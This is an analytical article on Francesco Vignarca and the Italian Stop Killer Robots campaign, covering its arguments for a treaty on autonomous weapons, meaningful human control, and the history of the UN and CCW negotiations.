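# Francesco Vignarca and the Stop Killer Robots campaign in Italy

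## Who Francesco Vignarca is and what the campaign asks for

Francesco Vignarca is an Italian disarmament campaigner who coordinates the campaigns of Rete Italiana Pace e Disarmo (the Italian Peace and Disarmament Network) and represents Stop Killer Robots in Italy. Stop Killer Robots is an international coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, which campaigners call killer robots. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. In December 2026, after thirteen years of campaigning and more than a decade of talks at the United Nations in Geneva, there was still no treaty.

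### An astrophysicist in the peace movement

Vignarca came to disarmament through the Catholic left. As a young man he spent three summers working with missionaries in Brazil, and he later handled communications for a regional group at the Genoa protests against globalisation. He described this background to the researcher Michal Onderco in January 2023, in the Wilson Center's *Interview with Francesco Vignarca* (2023). The interview is mostly about nuclear weapons, but he also describes in some detail how he works.

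He has master's degrees in astrophysics and sociology, and he connects his astrophysics training to his campaigning. He told Onderco that the Italian peace movement was large because the Church and the Communist Party were large, but that it argued on moral grounds and lacked the expertise of groups in northern Europe. He wanted to add numbers to its arguments. He recalled that at his first parliamentary hearing, members of the defence committee told him that someone who talked about disarmament did not belong there. He says nobody repeated this once it became clear that he knew the subject better than they did.

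Vignarca became national coordinator of Rete Italiana per il Disarmo, the Italian Disarmament Network, in 2004. The network merged with Rete della Pace, a peace network formed in 2014, on 21 September 2020, according to Pressenza's *Rete Italiana Pace e Disarmo*. He has been campaigns coordinator of the merged network since then.

Autonomous weapons are one of several causes Vignarca works on. The International Peace Bureau (IPB), which elected him to its board in 2025, also lists nuclear disarmament, arms exports, armed drones and military spending. In 2017 he co-founded Mil€x, an observatory on Italian military spending. Judging by their titles, the eight books in the IPB's selection of his work cover mercenaries, the F-35 fighter, nuclear arms and, in 2026, climate, but none is about autonomous weapons. The Forum on the Arms Trade lists him under five headings, including killer robots.

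More than 60 national organisations belong to the network, including the trade union CGIL and Arci, an association with local clubs all over Italy. In 2023 Vignarca put the network's budget at €50,000 a year, half of it his own salary, and he had one colleague, in Verona. He said the network was small by choice, because members would leave the work to it if it became one more organisation with its own staff. Instead, CGIL can rent the stage for a rally and a research institute can supply the analysis. All the groups support every campaign, including those they don't work on, and they go through all the campaigns, including the one on killer robots, at monthly meetings.

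This gives him more reach than the budget suggests, though the evidence comes mainly from him. He counted more than 1,100 media mentions of the network in 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine, and told Onderco that he could get a meeting with a relevant politician within a week. But two defence ministers from the centre-left Partito Democratico, Roberta Pinotti and Lorenzo Guerini, never met him, while ministers from the right did. He also said that he and the Istituto Affari Internazionali, a foreign-policy think tank in Rome, distrust each other. He finds it too close to the arms industry, and thinks its researchers see the network as politically one-sided.

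### The coalition and its Italian partners

Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic published an early case against these weapons, *Losing Humanity*, in November 2012. According to Rete Italiana per il Disarmo's *Note sulla campagna "Stop Killer Robots"* (2013), Stop Killer Robots was launched in London in April 2013 by a group of non-governmental organisations, some of which had campaigned against landmines and cluster munitions. By the end of 2025 the coalition had 301 member organisations in 76 countries, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Nine organisations sit on its steering committee, including Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Dutch peace group PAX, but none of them is Italian.

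The coalition became an independent association in Geneva in August 2025 and took in about 1.2 million Swiss francs in donations and grants by the end of that year. Little such money reaches national campaigns; members can apply for up to $5,000 per project. The coalition now also works on software that recommends targets to human officers, but its main aim is still a treaty on autonomous weapons.

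In Italy the formal member was Rete Italiana per il Disarmo, as Arci's *Stop Killer Robots* (2018) notes, and its successor has carried on the work. Three other groups supply most of the expertise:

- Archivio Disarmo is a research institute in Rome. Its president, Fabrizio Battistelli, is an honorary professor of sociology at Sapienza University of Rome. The institute organises much of the Italian campaign together with the network.
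- USPID, the Unione degli Scienziati per il Disarmo, is a union of scientists who work on arms control. It ran a seminar on the subject in Rome with the network and Archivio Disarmo, which USPID (2018) presented as a way to bring politicians, academics and campaigners together.
- The International Committee for Robot Arms Control is an association of academics with a seat on the coalition's steering committee. Its Italian members include Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science in Naples, and Daniele Amoroso, a lawyer in Cagliari.

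The groups overlap. Vignarca, Tamburrini, Amoroso and Diego Latella of USPID together promoted a 2019 appeal by researchers, Rete Italiana per il Disarmo's *Appello dei ricercatori di intelligenza artificiale, robotica e informatica e discipline collegate*. Vignarca also spoke alongside Tamburrini and Battistelli at Sapienza in December 2023, and IRIAD Review (2024), Archivio Disarmo's journal, introduced him as a "campaigner" beside the scholars. He made the same distinction to Onderco, saying that the scientists provide information at a scholarly level and the network can take it to the general public.

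### What makes a weapon autonomous

A remotely piloted drone has no crew on board, but a pilot, possibly thousands of kilometres away, still studies the camera image on a screen, chooses a target and fires.

The crew of an Israeli Harpy, by contrast, launches it towards an area where they expect enemy radars. It flies around searching for radar signals, and when it detects one that fits its programming, it dives on the source and explodes. The crew choose the area and the kind of target, but not the particular radar or the moment of the strike, and they may not know whether there is a radar there at all. No one can tell from the signal alone whether the antenna stands in an empty field or next to a school.

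The coalition draws the line in the same place in *Support the Investor Statement on Regulating Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a leaflet for investors written with the Italian asset manager Etica Funds. It wants a treaty to cover any system that, once a person has activated it, can apply force based on sensor readings without further human approval. The definition does not require artificial intelligence, and a simple sensor can be enough. Artificial intelligence matters in practice because the most advanced autonomous weapons depend on machine learning to perceive their surroundings and plan an attack, as Battistelli, Tamburrini and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lo stato dell'Intelligenza Artificiale in ambito militare e le prospettive di regolazione*. Their report, produced by Archivio Disarmo and USPID with funding from the Italian foreign ministry, uses a common three-step scale of human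 control. A human "in the loop" must authorise each strike, while a human "on the loop" supervises a weapon that acts by itself. When the human is "out of the loop", nobody exercises direct control.

Italian campaigners sometimes use a looser definition than the coalition's. A press release about a Senate meeting, Archivio Disarmo's *Killer robots, oggi al Senato l'incontro per fermare le armi autonome letali* (2026), describes weapons that select and hit targets "without human control". Under that definition, nobody could use an autonomous weapon under human control, and the only sensible policy would be to ban them all. The coalition's definition also covers weapons that strike without further approval but within limits a person has set. Its present demands only make sense under this second definition.

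### Meaningful human control

Meaningful human control (*controllo umano significativo*) is the demand that a person understand, decide on and answer for each use of force. The term includes "meaningful" because a person can be present without controlling anything. In an interview with Il Sole 24 Ore (2026), Battistelli gave the example of a captain who has ten seconds to approve or reject a strike proposed by a machine. The captain formally makes the decision, but he doesn't have enough time to check the proposal, so in effect he is approving the machine's choice.

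According to the coalition, users have meaningful control over a weapon when they understand how it works and the specific place where it may act, because otherwise they cannot predict what it will do. They lack that control if nobody can limit where or for how long the weapon operates, or if its type of target or area of operation could change during the mission without a person's approval.

The demand rests partly on international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. The rule of distinction requires attackers to direct their attacks at military targets and spare civilians. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Battistelli, Tamburrini and colleagues doubt that present systems can apply either rule on a battlefield, where the enemy is trying to deceive them. They also concede that states widely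 invoke meaningful human control without having agreed on what it means. This weakens the legal demand, because a government can endorse the phrase and still argue that the captain's ten seconds satisfy it.

### Digital dehumanisation

Digital dehumanisation means reducing people to data that machines then use to make decisions or take actions affecting them. The coalition applies the term well beyond warfare, and regards autonomous weapons as being at the severe end of the harms caused by automated decisions. It argues that a weapon that finds people through sensors treats them as objects that match a pattern, which degrades soldiers as much as civilians.

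This objection would apply even if the weapon made no mistakes. Better sensors and more careful testing might one day resolve the doubts about distinction and proportionality, but a machine would still be selecting people to kill. Battistelli, Tamburrini and colleagues trace a version of the argument to Christof Heyns, then a UN special rapporteur, who wrote in 2013 that the victim of such a weapon has no chance to appeal to the humanity of someone on the other side.

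One could fairly object that the victim of an artillery shell or a cruise missile has no such chance either. That leaves the narrower argument that a person decided to attack the shell's target. People who think this makes a moral difference have a reason to ban autonomous weapons that target people, however accurate they become, while others will want to know whether the machine kills fewer civilians than a soldier would.

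### What the treaty would ban and what it would regulate

The coalition now wants a two-tier treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest, rather than the ban on all of them that it once sought. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a guardian of humanitarian law, proposed such a scheme in 2021 and restated it in June 2026 in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*.

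The ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons that carry an unacceptable risk of breaking humanitarian law, namely those with unpredictable effects and those that target people directly. For all others, it would restrict the types of target, the area, duration and scale of use, and the situations in which armed forces may use them. It says explicitly that it does not aim to ban all autonomous weapons.

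As a rough example, the scheme's ban on targeting people would not cover the Harpy, which attacks radars. A state could keep the weapon if its users could foresee its effects well enough, but might have to confine it to military radars, in a bounded area away from civilians, for a limited flying time. A small drone that targeted individuals by their faces or body heat would be illegal under any conditions.

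The coalition's first tier differs slightly. It would ban weapons that do not allow meaningful human control, and weapons that target people, even when a human does have control. In practice the two lists overlap heavily, because users who cannot predict a weapon's effects have no meaningful control over it. In these texts, neither organisation explains how the ban on targeting people would apply to an autonomous weapon that attacks crewed tanks.

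### Why the forum matters

States have mostly discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 member states that meet in Geneva. The treaty regulates particular weapons through separate protocols, and campaigners have wanted a new one. A 1995 protocol is a good precedent because it banned blinding lasers before armies used them widely. The chair of the convention's expert group has drafted a "rolling text", which the ICRC considers a solid basis for a two-tier agreement.

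The CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a proposal that all the others support, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which draws on the Guardian. In November 2026, resistance from big arms producers, including the United States and Russia, left the convention's review conference with an agreement that may never lead to binding rules, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

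The UN General Assembly votes by majority, and no state has a veto. Its resolutions do not bind governments as a treaty does, but it can vote to open treaty negotiations. It did so for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which states adopted in 2017 without any nuclear-armed country taking part. Vignarca's network campaigned for that treaty, and he counts helping to bring it about as one of the network's few successes on nuclear arms. Italy had not signed the treaty when he spoke to Onderco.

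The choice of forum is therefore partly a choice about which states will join the treaty. The consensus rule gives states that build autonomous weapons a reason to keep negotiating, but it also lets them block any proposal. A majority can write stronger rules, but those states may then refuse to join. Vignarca's remarks on nuclear weapons suggest that he would accept that risk. He told Onderco that "norms are quite important, even when they lack implementation", and added that the job is not finished once the law is written down. Most governments have so far tried to avoid the choice. In December 2025, 164 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons calling on the parties to the CCW to complete their draft in Geneva.

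## 2013 to 2019: the call for a pre-emptive ban reaches Italy

In November 2013 Rete Italiana per il Disarmo published notes that gave Italian readers the case for a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons. Vignarca was the network's national coordinator at the time, but the notes are unsigned. The opening follows the London launch release of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013), as the coalition then called itself. The questions and answers are largely a shortened translation of Human Rights Watch's *Q&A on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), published that October. The network's own views appear mainly in what it cut and added.

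### No human judgement, and no one to blame

The network wanted a treaty banning the development, production and use of these weapons, and it listed four main concerns. The first was that robots lack human judgement and cannot understand context. A soldier facing people without uniforms at close quarters has to work out what each of them intends, partly by reading their emotions. According to the notes, it is doubtful that anyone could program a machine to do this, or to weigh civilian harm against military advantage.

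In *Per la messa al bando delle armi autonome* (2018), the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini gave the example of the SGR-A1, a fixed sentry gun that Samsung developed for the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. In one of its two modes, it can open fire on a person without human approval. Nobody may enter the zone, so the gun mostly has to tell people from animals and from trees moving in the wind. Even there, Tamburrini argued, it has trouble recognising a wounded soldier, or one who surrenders in any way other than standing upright, facing the gun, with his hands up. It might also mistake a refugee running south for an attacker.

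This criticism applies to the machines of the time and might not apply to better ones. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin, whom Tamburrini cites, accepted the technical doubts but wanted only a moratorium, lasting until tests showed that an autonomous weapon would very probably obey humanitarian law as well as competent, well-trained soldiers do. Tamburrini replied that nobody yet knew how to design such tests. That is a good reason to keep the moratorium going, but a permanent ban needs an argument that would still hold if a weapon passed them.

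The second concern was a responsibility gap. The notes raise the question of who would be legally responsible if an autonomous weapon killed a group of civilians: the commander, the programmer, or one of the manufacturers of its many sensors, computers, components and programs. Each has an excuse, since the commander didn't choose the target, the programmer knew nothing of the place, and the manufacturer may have supplied a part that worked as intended.

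According to the notes, accountability matters for two reasons. People who expect to answer for their actions are less likely to commit war crimes or be careless. Accountability also gives victims recognition that someone wronged them and the satisfaction of seeing that person punished. The notes add that without it, some military leaders might choose autonomous weapons over others because the leaders would be harder to blame for the results.

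*Uso e sviluppo delle armi autonome* (Ronzitti, 2018), a paper for the Italian parliament and foreign ministry, complicates this argument. Ronzitti wrote it for the Istituto Affari Internazionali, the think tank that Vignarca distrusts. He separates the responsibility of states from that of individuals. A state that uses an autonomous weapon in breach of the laws of war must make reparation, including compensation, whether or not anyone is convicted. He reports the American view that individuals remain responsible too, particularly those who decide to use the weapon and must judge, on the information they have, whether its use is lawful.

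In the American view, there is often no gap in responsibility, because a commander who sends a weapon that cannot recognise civilians into a crowded town has broken the law himself, whatever the machine does next. The case is harder when the commander had good reason to expect a lawful strike and got an unlawful one. Ronzitti asks, without answering, whether the manufacturer, the planners, the person who coded the algorithms or the operator who pressed the button should answer for a malfunction. He says that government experts in Geneva had reached no conclusion on this in 2017.

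Ordinary missiles also malfunction, sometimes through nobody's fault. The responsibility gap counts against autonomous weapons in particular only if such cases are more common with them. Tamburrini's chapter suggests why they might be. A weapon that works in one environment can fail in another, and the commander has to decide before launch which kind of environment he is facing. If he cannot tell, a court could close the gap by punishing him for a reckless launch. The gap remains only if the court excuses him because nobody could have known, so it is narrower than the notes' list of suspects suggests. State compensation would give victims some of the recognition they are owed, but it would do little to deter an individual officer.

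### An arms race and easier wars

The third concern was an arms race. If some countries used autonomous weapons, others might feel obliged to abandon their restraint. According to the notes, countries should reach an agreement before large investments, technological momentum and new military doctrine made it hard to change course.

The fourth was that states would go to war more readily if they expected to lose fewer soldiers. The notes cover this in one sentence, but the roboticist Marco Dorigo, a pioneer of swarm intelligence, explained it more fully in il manifesto in April 2019. He told Gonnelli, in *If a robot commits a war crime, who is responsible?*, that a government able to send machines to the front would only need to identify an enemy and wouldn't need war propaganda to win over the public.

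Remotely piloted drones also keep soldiers out of danger, so this concern applies well beyond autonomous weapons. Treating fewer military deaths as a danger is also hard to reconcile with another passage in the notes, which calls saving soldiers' lives a sensible goal.

### The advantages the network conceded

According to the notes, supporters of autonomous weapons believed that armies would need fewer soldiers on the battlefield. They also thought the weapons might find and hit targets faster and more precisely than people can, and would not be affected by pain, hunger, exhaustion, fear, anger or the instinct for self-defence. The network called these features "superficially positive", a phrase it added to the Human Rights Watch text.

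It replied that a machine without fear or anger also has no compassion, which can stop soldiers from killing civilians even when their commanders order it. It also argued that autonomous weapons would protect soldiers but probably put civilians in more danger, and that semi-autonomous weapons, with a human deciding when to use lethal force, could perhaps offer many of the same benefits.

The last reply doesn't adequately address speed. Tamburrini, who wanted a ban himself, points out that the delay in controlling a distant drone can exceed a second. A remotely piloted aircraft therefore has little chance in a dogfight against a good fighter pilot, while one that chose its own targets and decided when to fire might win. Interference with control signals creates similar pressure for autonomy under water. A ban would require armies to give up a real military advantage, and the campaign's argument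 would have been stronger if it had acknowledged this.

The notes also end with a section on armed drones that is not in the Human Rights Watch original. It describes them as the prelude to autonomous weapons and recounts American strikes in Pakistan and Yemen that had killed civilians. But these drones had human pilots, whose judgement and compassion had not prevented the deaths. The network blamed American secrecy and the lack of rules. That complaint is fair, but it implies that a human decision protects civilians only if rules also govern what the human may decide.

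### Why a ban and not regulation

According to the notes, a ban would protect civilians better than regulation because it would be more complete, clearer and easier to enforce. Regulation would let the weapons exist and then spread. Repressive governments and armed groups could acquire them and ignore the rules. Autocrats would find them especially useful because even loyal troops may refuse to fire on their own people.

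The network cut Human Rights Watch's explanation of the point about enforcement. Under regulation, someone would have to check each use of a weapon against the rules, and states could argue about terms such as "populated area", whereas a ban would make any use illegal. This is probably the best argument for a ban in either text. The argument about autocrats is less convincing, because a dictator who ignores regulations can ignore a ban too. A ban might still make the weapons harder for him to buy if the countries able to build them had joined it.

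The case for acting early was that governments rarely give up a technology once they have invested in it, especially if their rivals have it. The network added the example of nuclear weapons. It cited the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent for a pre-emptive ban, and suggested national moratoriums as a first step during the treaty negotiations.

Ronzitti reports that opponents of a ban considered the laser comparison inappropriate. The protocol prohibits only laser weapons meant to blind people permanently, and does not cover other military lasers that may blind someone by accident. It is a precedent for banning a weapon before armies use it, but a poor one for banning a whole technology. Ronzitti also warned that a treaty would have little effect without the most technologically advanced countries, and therefore advised against negotiating outside the CCW.

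He also raises the question of whether a ban would cover existing ship defences, which the notes don't address. Many warships carry guns that, once someone has switched them on, select and shoot down incoming missiles without further action by the crew. Forty-five countries have such systems, and one of his examples is the Italian Dardo. Human Rights Watch had said that defences of this kind might count as "automatic" and fall outside the ban, that states usually settle definitions at the end of treaty negotiations, and that civilian robotics research could continue. The network left these points out of its translation, so Italian officials could not learn from the notes what they would be giving up.

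### From ministers to researchers

The campaign began with unusually good access to politicians. On 13 November 2013 Jody Williams, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines, met the foreign minister, Emma Bonino, and the president of the Senate, Pietro Grasso. She also addressed a packed Senate hearing and spoke briefly with the prime minister, Enrico Letta. Bonino told Williams that she kept a copy of *Losing Humanity* in her office, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *High-level outreach in Italy* (2013). That account quotes Giuseppe Schiavello on behalf of the Italian campaigners and doesn't mention Vignarca.

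Williams reminded il Fatto Quotidiano that Italy had been among the leading makers of landmines before becoming one of the most active supporters of the ban on them. She hoped Italy would do the same with autonomous weapons, even if Italian companies helped to develop them. Bonino agreed that Italy should take part in the debate but did not go as far as supporting a ban.

Parliament voted on the question in December 2017, but accounts of the result differ. According to USPID's *Killer robots* (2018), a motion for a ban by the deputy Stefano Quintarelli failed, and parliament passed "rather generic" texts broadly in line with the campaign's aims. Ronzitti says that a motion by the deputy Carrozza and others passed on 6 December. He describes it as seeking an international moratorium on developing the weapons, and a ban within Italy on developing and selling them. Both motions may have come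 up in the same debate, but if Ronzitti's summary matches the text that passed, that text was more specific than "generic" suggests.

Rete Italiana per il Disarmo's *Dal dibattito in sede ONU forte convergenza* (2018), a press release from April of that year, announced "strong convergence" in Geneva on the need for a treaty. It reported that twenty-six states now wanted a ban, including the newcomers Austria, China, Colombia and Djibouti, though China said it meant only a ban on use. But it also reported that France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States explicitly refused to start negotiations. Any one of these five could block negotiations, because the forum works by consensus. The coalition nevertheless called for a finished treaty by the end of 2019.

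The release quotes Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch and Noel Sharkey of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, and lists Vignarca at the bottom as the Italian contact. He had a speaking part in the meeting that the network, USPID and Archivio Disarmo held beside parliament in Rome on 5 July. The organisers wanted to put the subject back before parliament and explore a possible law. The second half of the meeting was about what position Italy would take. The programme put Vignarca alongside Luca Frusone of the Five Star Movement and Erasmo Palazzotto of the left-wing Liberi e Uguali, both from the defence committee. It listed Lia Quartapelle of the Partito Democratico only as invited, and named no member of parliament from the right.

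Early in 2019 Vignarca and three academics turned to researchers. Rete Italiana per il Disarmo's *Appello dei ricercatori di intelligenza artificiale, robotica e informatica* gave four reasons for opposing autonomous weapons:

- They seriously threaten respect for humanitarian law.
- They can break the chain of command through which investigators identify those responsible for war crimes.
- They let machines decide whether a human being lives or dies.
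- They prevent potential victims from appealing to the humanity they share with their enemies.

The last two reasons, which were not among the notes' four numbered concerns, belong with the objection to digital dehumanisation. That objection applies even to a weapon that makes no mistakes. The appeal also warned that autonomous weapons fighting each other could escalate a conflict too fast for people to understand or control. It no longer argued that saving soldiers' lives would make war more likely.

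The text was positive about artificial intelligence in general and listed national defence among the fields it could improve. It followed an international researchers' letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which also called for a ban and has 34,378 signatures. *AI researchers should not retreat from battlefield robots*, an article in The Conversation, criticised that letter for in effect telling researchers to abandon work on autonomous weapons when they should engage with it. The Italian appeal called on the government and parliament to support a binding treaty, starting at the CCW meeting in Geneva on 25 March 2019, and did not ask researchers to abandon such work. It carries the names of its four promoters and invites others to sign by writing to the network.

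Sympathetic researchers did not all see the question in the same way. Dorigo had signed two petitions against killer robots and shared the worry about who would answer for a machine's mistakes. But he told il manifesto that the important question about errors was whether autonomous systems made more or fewer than the human-controlled systems they would replace. Someone who takes that view could change sides if the machines improved, but the appeal's third and fourth reasons would still apply.

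### Where the Italian government stood

Italy made its first statement on the subject in Geneva the same week Williams visited Rome. Ambassador Vinicio Mati said that nobody could predict how such weapons would affect humanitarian law, and that states should begin to assess it. By April 2016 the government had found a reason to go slowly, which was the need for a shared definition. *Towards a working definition of LAWS* (2016), by the Italian delegation to the Conference on Disarmament, called a shared definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) "the fundamental step" from which everything else would follow. Sharkey's answer, in the 2018 press release, was that states could agree on the principle of meaningful human control and get past their differences over definitions.

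In 2018, USPID described the Italian government as opposed to both a ban and new regulation. Italy considered general restrictions "premature" and thought existing humanitarian law was enough to judge each system case by case. Ronzitti describes a milder position, saying that in 2016 Italy supported rules built around meaningful human control and objected only to a complete ban. Both agree that the government did not want the treaty the campaign sought.

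Italy was not very active either. Ronzitti notes that it sent no government expert to the 2017 talks and submitted no working paper, while its ministries were still consulting each other and the companies concerned. He wanted Italy to take a larger part and develop its own doctrine, with a role for industry. So the think tank and the campaigners both thought Italy was doing too little, although they wanted different things from it. In April 2018, Italy's ambassador in Geneva again called the CCW the "natural forum" for the subject (Incarnato, 2018, *General exchange of views*).

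In a statement after a Vienna conference on urban warfare in October 2019, the Italian delegation to the Conference on Disarmament described human control as "fundamental". This was the campaign's language, but by then it committed a government to very little. PAX's *Convergence?* (2019) found that all European states accepted some limit to autonomy in weapons and seemed to agree that human control was the central issue. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Country Views on Killer Robots* (2020) listed 30 supporters of a ban in March 2020, including Austria and the Holy See but not Italy.

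## 2020 to 2024: from banning a weapon to requiring human control

On 6 December 2023 Vignarca explained the campaign to a theatre full of physics and sociology students at Sapienza University in Rome. Tamburrini and Battistelli also spoke, as did Giorgio Parisi, who won the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics. The transcript in IRIAD Review's *Intelligenza Artificiale* (2024) sets out Vignarca's case at length and in his own words, unlike the unsigned notes of 2013. He was now asking for human control over any weapon that an army may use, whereas in 2013 the network had wanted to ban a type of weapon.

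### Gunpowder, murder and drones

Vignarca began by telling the students that new military technology changes politics more than it changes tactics. He thought the way nuclear weapons had changed relations between states since 1945 mattered more than the differences between the bombs now stationed in Italy and those that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Gunpowder had also changed how people thought about war and made them more willing to start one. He expected artificial intelligence to have effects on that scale.

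In 2022, however, the foundation of the Italian arms manufacturer Leonardo judged that the technology was still far from overturning military affairs, as Battistelli and colleagues report. If the foundation was right, Vignarca's comparison with gunpowder was only a forecast, but countries also had more time to agree on a treaty before the weapons spread.

Vignarca then said it annoyed him that when peace groups appeal to humanitarian law, people reply that armies break it anyway. He answered that nobody would take murder out of the criminal code just because murders still happen. A law tells people what they should do and makes it possible to punish those who don't. It also changes behaviour over time, and he thought people acted differently in 2023 than in 1823 partly because of the laws passed in between.

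This is a good answer to the objection that a rule is useless unless everyone obeys it, but it works less well for governments that never accept the rule. The criminal code applies to a murderer whether or not he accepts it, whereas a treaty binds only the states that join it. To influence the others, Vignarca has to rely on slow change in what people find acceptable, and he gave the students no example of a country that had changed its behaviour because of a treaty it had refused to sign.

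Vignarca next argued that war is too complicated for simplified models. He recalled the joke about a physicist who can calculate how many eggs a hen lays, provided the hen is spherical. The sentry guns in the Korean demilitarised zone operate in conditions close to such a simplified model, and he said even they caused problems. In a real war, the enemy looks for ways to deceive the machine, which Vignarca compared to thieves getting past a supposedly perfect security system in the *Ocean's Eleven* films. He wanted a person involved who could reason and feel empathy.

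Enemies deceive soldiers too, so this argument holds only if there is reason to think that machines will do worse. Tamburrini had just given one by describing a Wall Street crash that began when two automatic trading systems interacted in a way nobody had foreseen. If an enemy deceived weapons running the same software, a hundred of them could repeat a single soldier's mistake before anyone noticed.

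Vignarca's last argument from experience was about drones. He described an operator who says goodbye to his wife and children in the morning, enters a compound in Las Vegas and attacks a target in Pakistan with a joystick. Sending aircraft and crews abroad takes money and logistics that voters can see. A drone strike takes much less of both, so he thought politicians found it easier to approve. He said, without citing a source, that dozens of unreported drone raids were still taking place in four countries. He asked how much further autonomous weapons would lower the threshold for using force if drones had already lowered it.

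The answer is less obvious than he implied. The operator in Las Vegas is already safe, so replacing him with software wouldn't protect any more of the attacker's soldiers. It would reduce the need for operators and radio links, so a government could launch many more strikes at once. That is a stronger reason to worry about the scale of a war than to expect more wars.

### Choosing targets in Gaza

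When Vignarca spoke, Israel had been bombing Gaza for two months, and its army was using artificial intelligence to select targets. In the same issue of IRIAD Review, Maurizio Simoncelli of Archivio Disarmo identifies one of the systems as Gospel, which combines many kinds of data to suggest targets. He reports that it would allow the army to double its number of targeted attacks.

Vignarca said that this was not yet an autonomous weapon, but he used it to illustrate the campaign's two main moral objections. He asked the students to imagine software calculating that a strike in one place would have less impact than a strike somewhere else. Enemies had always dehumanised each other culturally and politically, he said, and now they were doing it technically too. He then asked who would be to blame if the bomb hit a school or a hospital: the pilot, the colonel who sent him, or the data the system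 had analysed.

Officers had to estimate civilian deaths long before they had such software, because the rule of proportionality requires it. Vignarca's objection about dehumanisation must therefore be that people stop looking at what the number represents, not that they calculate it.

His question about blame differs from the usual responsibility gap because people still approved these strikes, so a court would know whom to charge. If the colonel had a duty to check the data, he cannot excuse himself by blaming it. But he may have had no real chance to check it and spot the mistake. According to Battistelli and Farruggia (2025), in *Intelligenza artificiale vs intelligenza popolare*, the Israeli army had tested algorithms in Gaza that left the operator thirty seconds to decide whether to press the button.

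### Defining the permitted weapon

The Gaza example also exposed a problem for the campaign, because a treaty on weapons that attack without further human approval would not cover software that recommends targets to an officer. Vignarca's approach to definitions could avoid this problem.

He told the students that the talks in Geneva had become a "Vietnam", partly because of arguments over definitions, and that the great powers were playing for time. He said the coalition, the Red Cross and the UN Secretary-General had therefore decided to define which systems should be permitted instead. "I can't define for you what an autonomous weapon system is," he said, but he could define a permitted one as a system that remained under meaningful human control, and he didn't care how the engineers achieved that.

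If a treaty bans a defined category of weapons, a government can argue that its new weapon falls outside the category, and Battistelli and colleagues cite a count of fourteen different definitions. Under Vignarca's rule, the government would instead have to show that a person controls the weapon, whatever it is called. The rule would also apply to weapons not yet invented and to the systems in Gaza.

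But it moves much of the dispute to the word "meaningful". Israel could defend its thirty seconds as meaningful, and a government could do the same for the ten seconds of Battistelli's captain. More time might not solve the problem. Battistelli and colleagues warn that formal supervision can become symbolic because people tend to defer to the machine. Tamburrini told the students about Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who correctly judged a computer warning of five American missiles to be an error. Tamburrini doubted that an officer today would contradict a system that had processed more data than a person could study in a lifetime.

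Even so, this is probably a better dispute to have than one over whether a machine is "autonomous", which is partly a question about words. Investigators can find out how long an operator had to decide, what information he saw and how often he rejected the machine's proposals. Battistelli and colleagues attribute to the Red Cross a list of duties that would make such checks easier. States would have to design weapons so that people can supervise them and intervene, set up procedures for approving and monitoring them, and keep a clear chain of responsibility. Vignarca also conceded that the years of debate about definitions had been essential, because people must be able to apply a law. His formula could help start negotiations, but the negotiators would still have to set the limits.

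Vignarca's formula would also allow a weapon that targets individual people under close human supervision, which the coalition wants to ban. The audience did hear about that part of the policy, because Tamburrini had explained the Red Cross proposal a few minutes earlier, including its ban on using autonomous weapons against people.

The coalition seems to have moved gradually from a total ban to the two-tier approach. In March 2020, a year before the Red Cross made its proposal, it was still counting supporters of a ban. In July 2022 it invited members of parliament around the world to sign a pledge supporting human control and negotiations on a binding treaty. In an undated petition for the general public, Amnesty International demands human control over the use of force and a ban on machines that target people. By October 2024 the coalition was describing its goal as a law "to regulate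 autonomy in weapons systems" (Asaro, 2024, *Acceptance speech by Peter Asaro on behalf of the Stop Killer Robots*).

However, Vignarca still used the old language of a ban. Shortly after explaining which weapons would be permitted, he told the students that the aim was a treaty to ban "this type of weapon". Students could easily have left the theatre unsure whether he wanted to ban all autonomous weapons or only some.

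### The UN vote of 2023

The printed transcript garbles Vignarca's good news about the United Nations. In it, he says that about a month earlier the First Committee, which handles disarmament for the General Assembly, had voted overwhelmingly to create an advisory body on artificial intelligence. The editors added a long footnote about that body, but by their own account the Secretary-General had announced it on 26 October, and it had nothing to do with the committee's vote.

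The committee had in fact adopted resolution L.56, the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons, as the network explained in a statement published by Atlas of Wars. The rest of Vignarca's account fits this resolution, since he also talked about a treaty and about a report that states would discuss the following year. The General Assembly later adopted the text as resolution 78/241.

The network's statement was more cautious than his speech, in which he presented the vote as a step towards a treaty banning the weapons. The network called the vote a major step forward but noted that the resolution did not call for negotiations. He also gave Italy too little credit when he said he was glad it had voted in favour "for once", since according to the network Italy had co-sponsored the text, which Austria introduced.

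The resolution contains several of the campaign's warnings, expressing concern about an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of autonomous weapons to armed groups. Italy had considered new restrictions premature in 2018. By supporting the resolution, it endorsed much of what the campaigners said about the dangers, without accepting the ban they had originally sought. Asaro credits the coalition's lobbying with getting the resolution adopted, but he doesn't say what persuaded Italy.

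Vignarca predicted that, because of the vote, the countries that had blocked progress in the CCW would no longer be able to do so. If the CCW talks in Geneva failed, the others could negotiate elsewhere, as they had for the treaties on landmines in 1997, cluster munitions in 2008 and nuclear weapons. Of these treaties, only the nuclear ban came out of a General Assembly vote. Willing governments negotiated the other two in their own conferences, despite opposition from the main powers' military leaders, as IRIAD Review notes. The protocol on blinding lasers, the only precedent Vignarca gave for banning a weapon before its wide use, came from the CCW.

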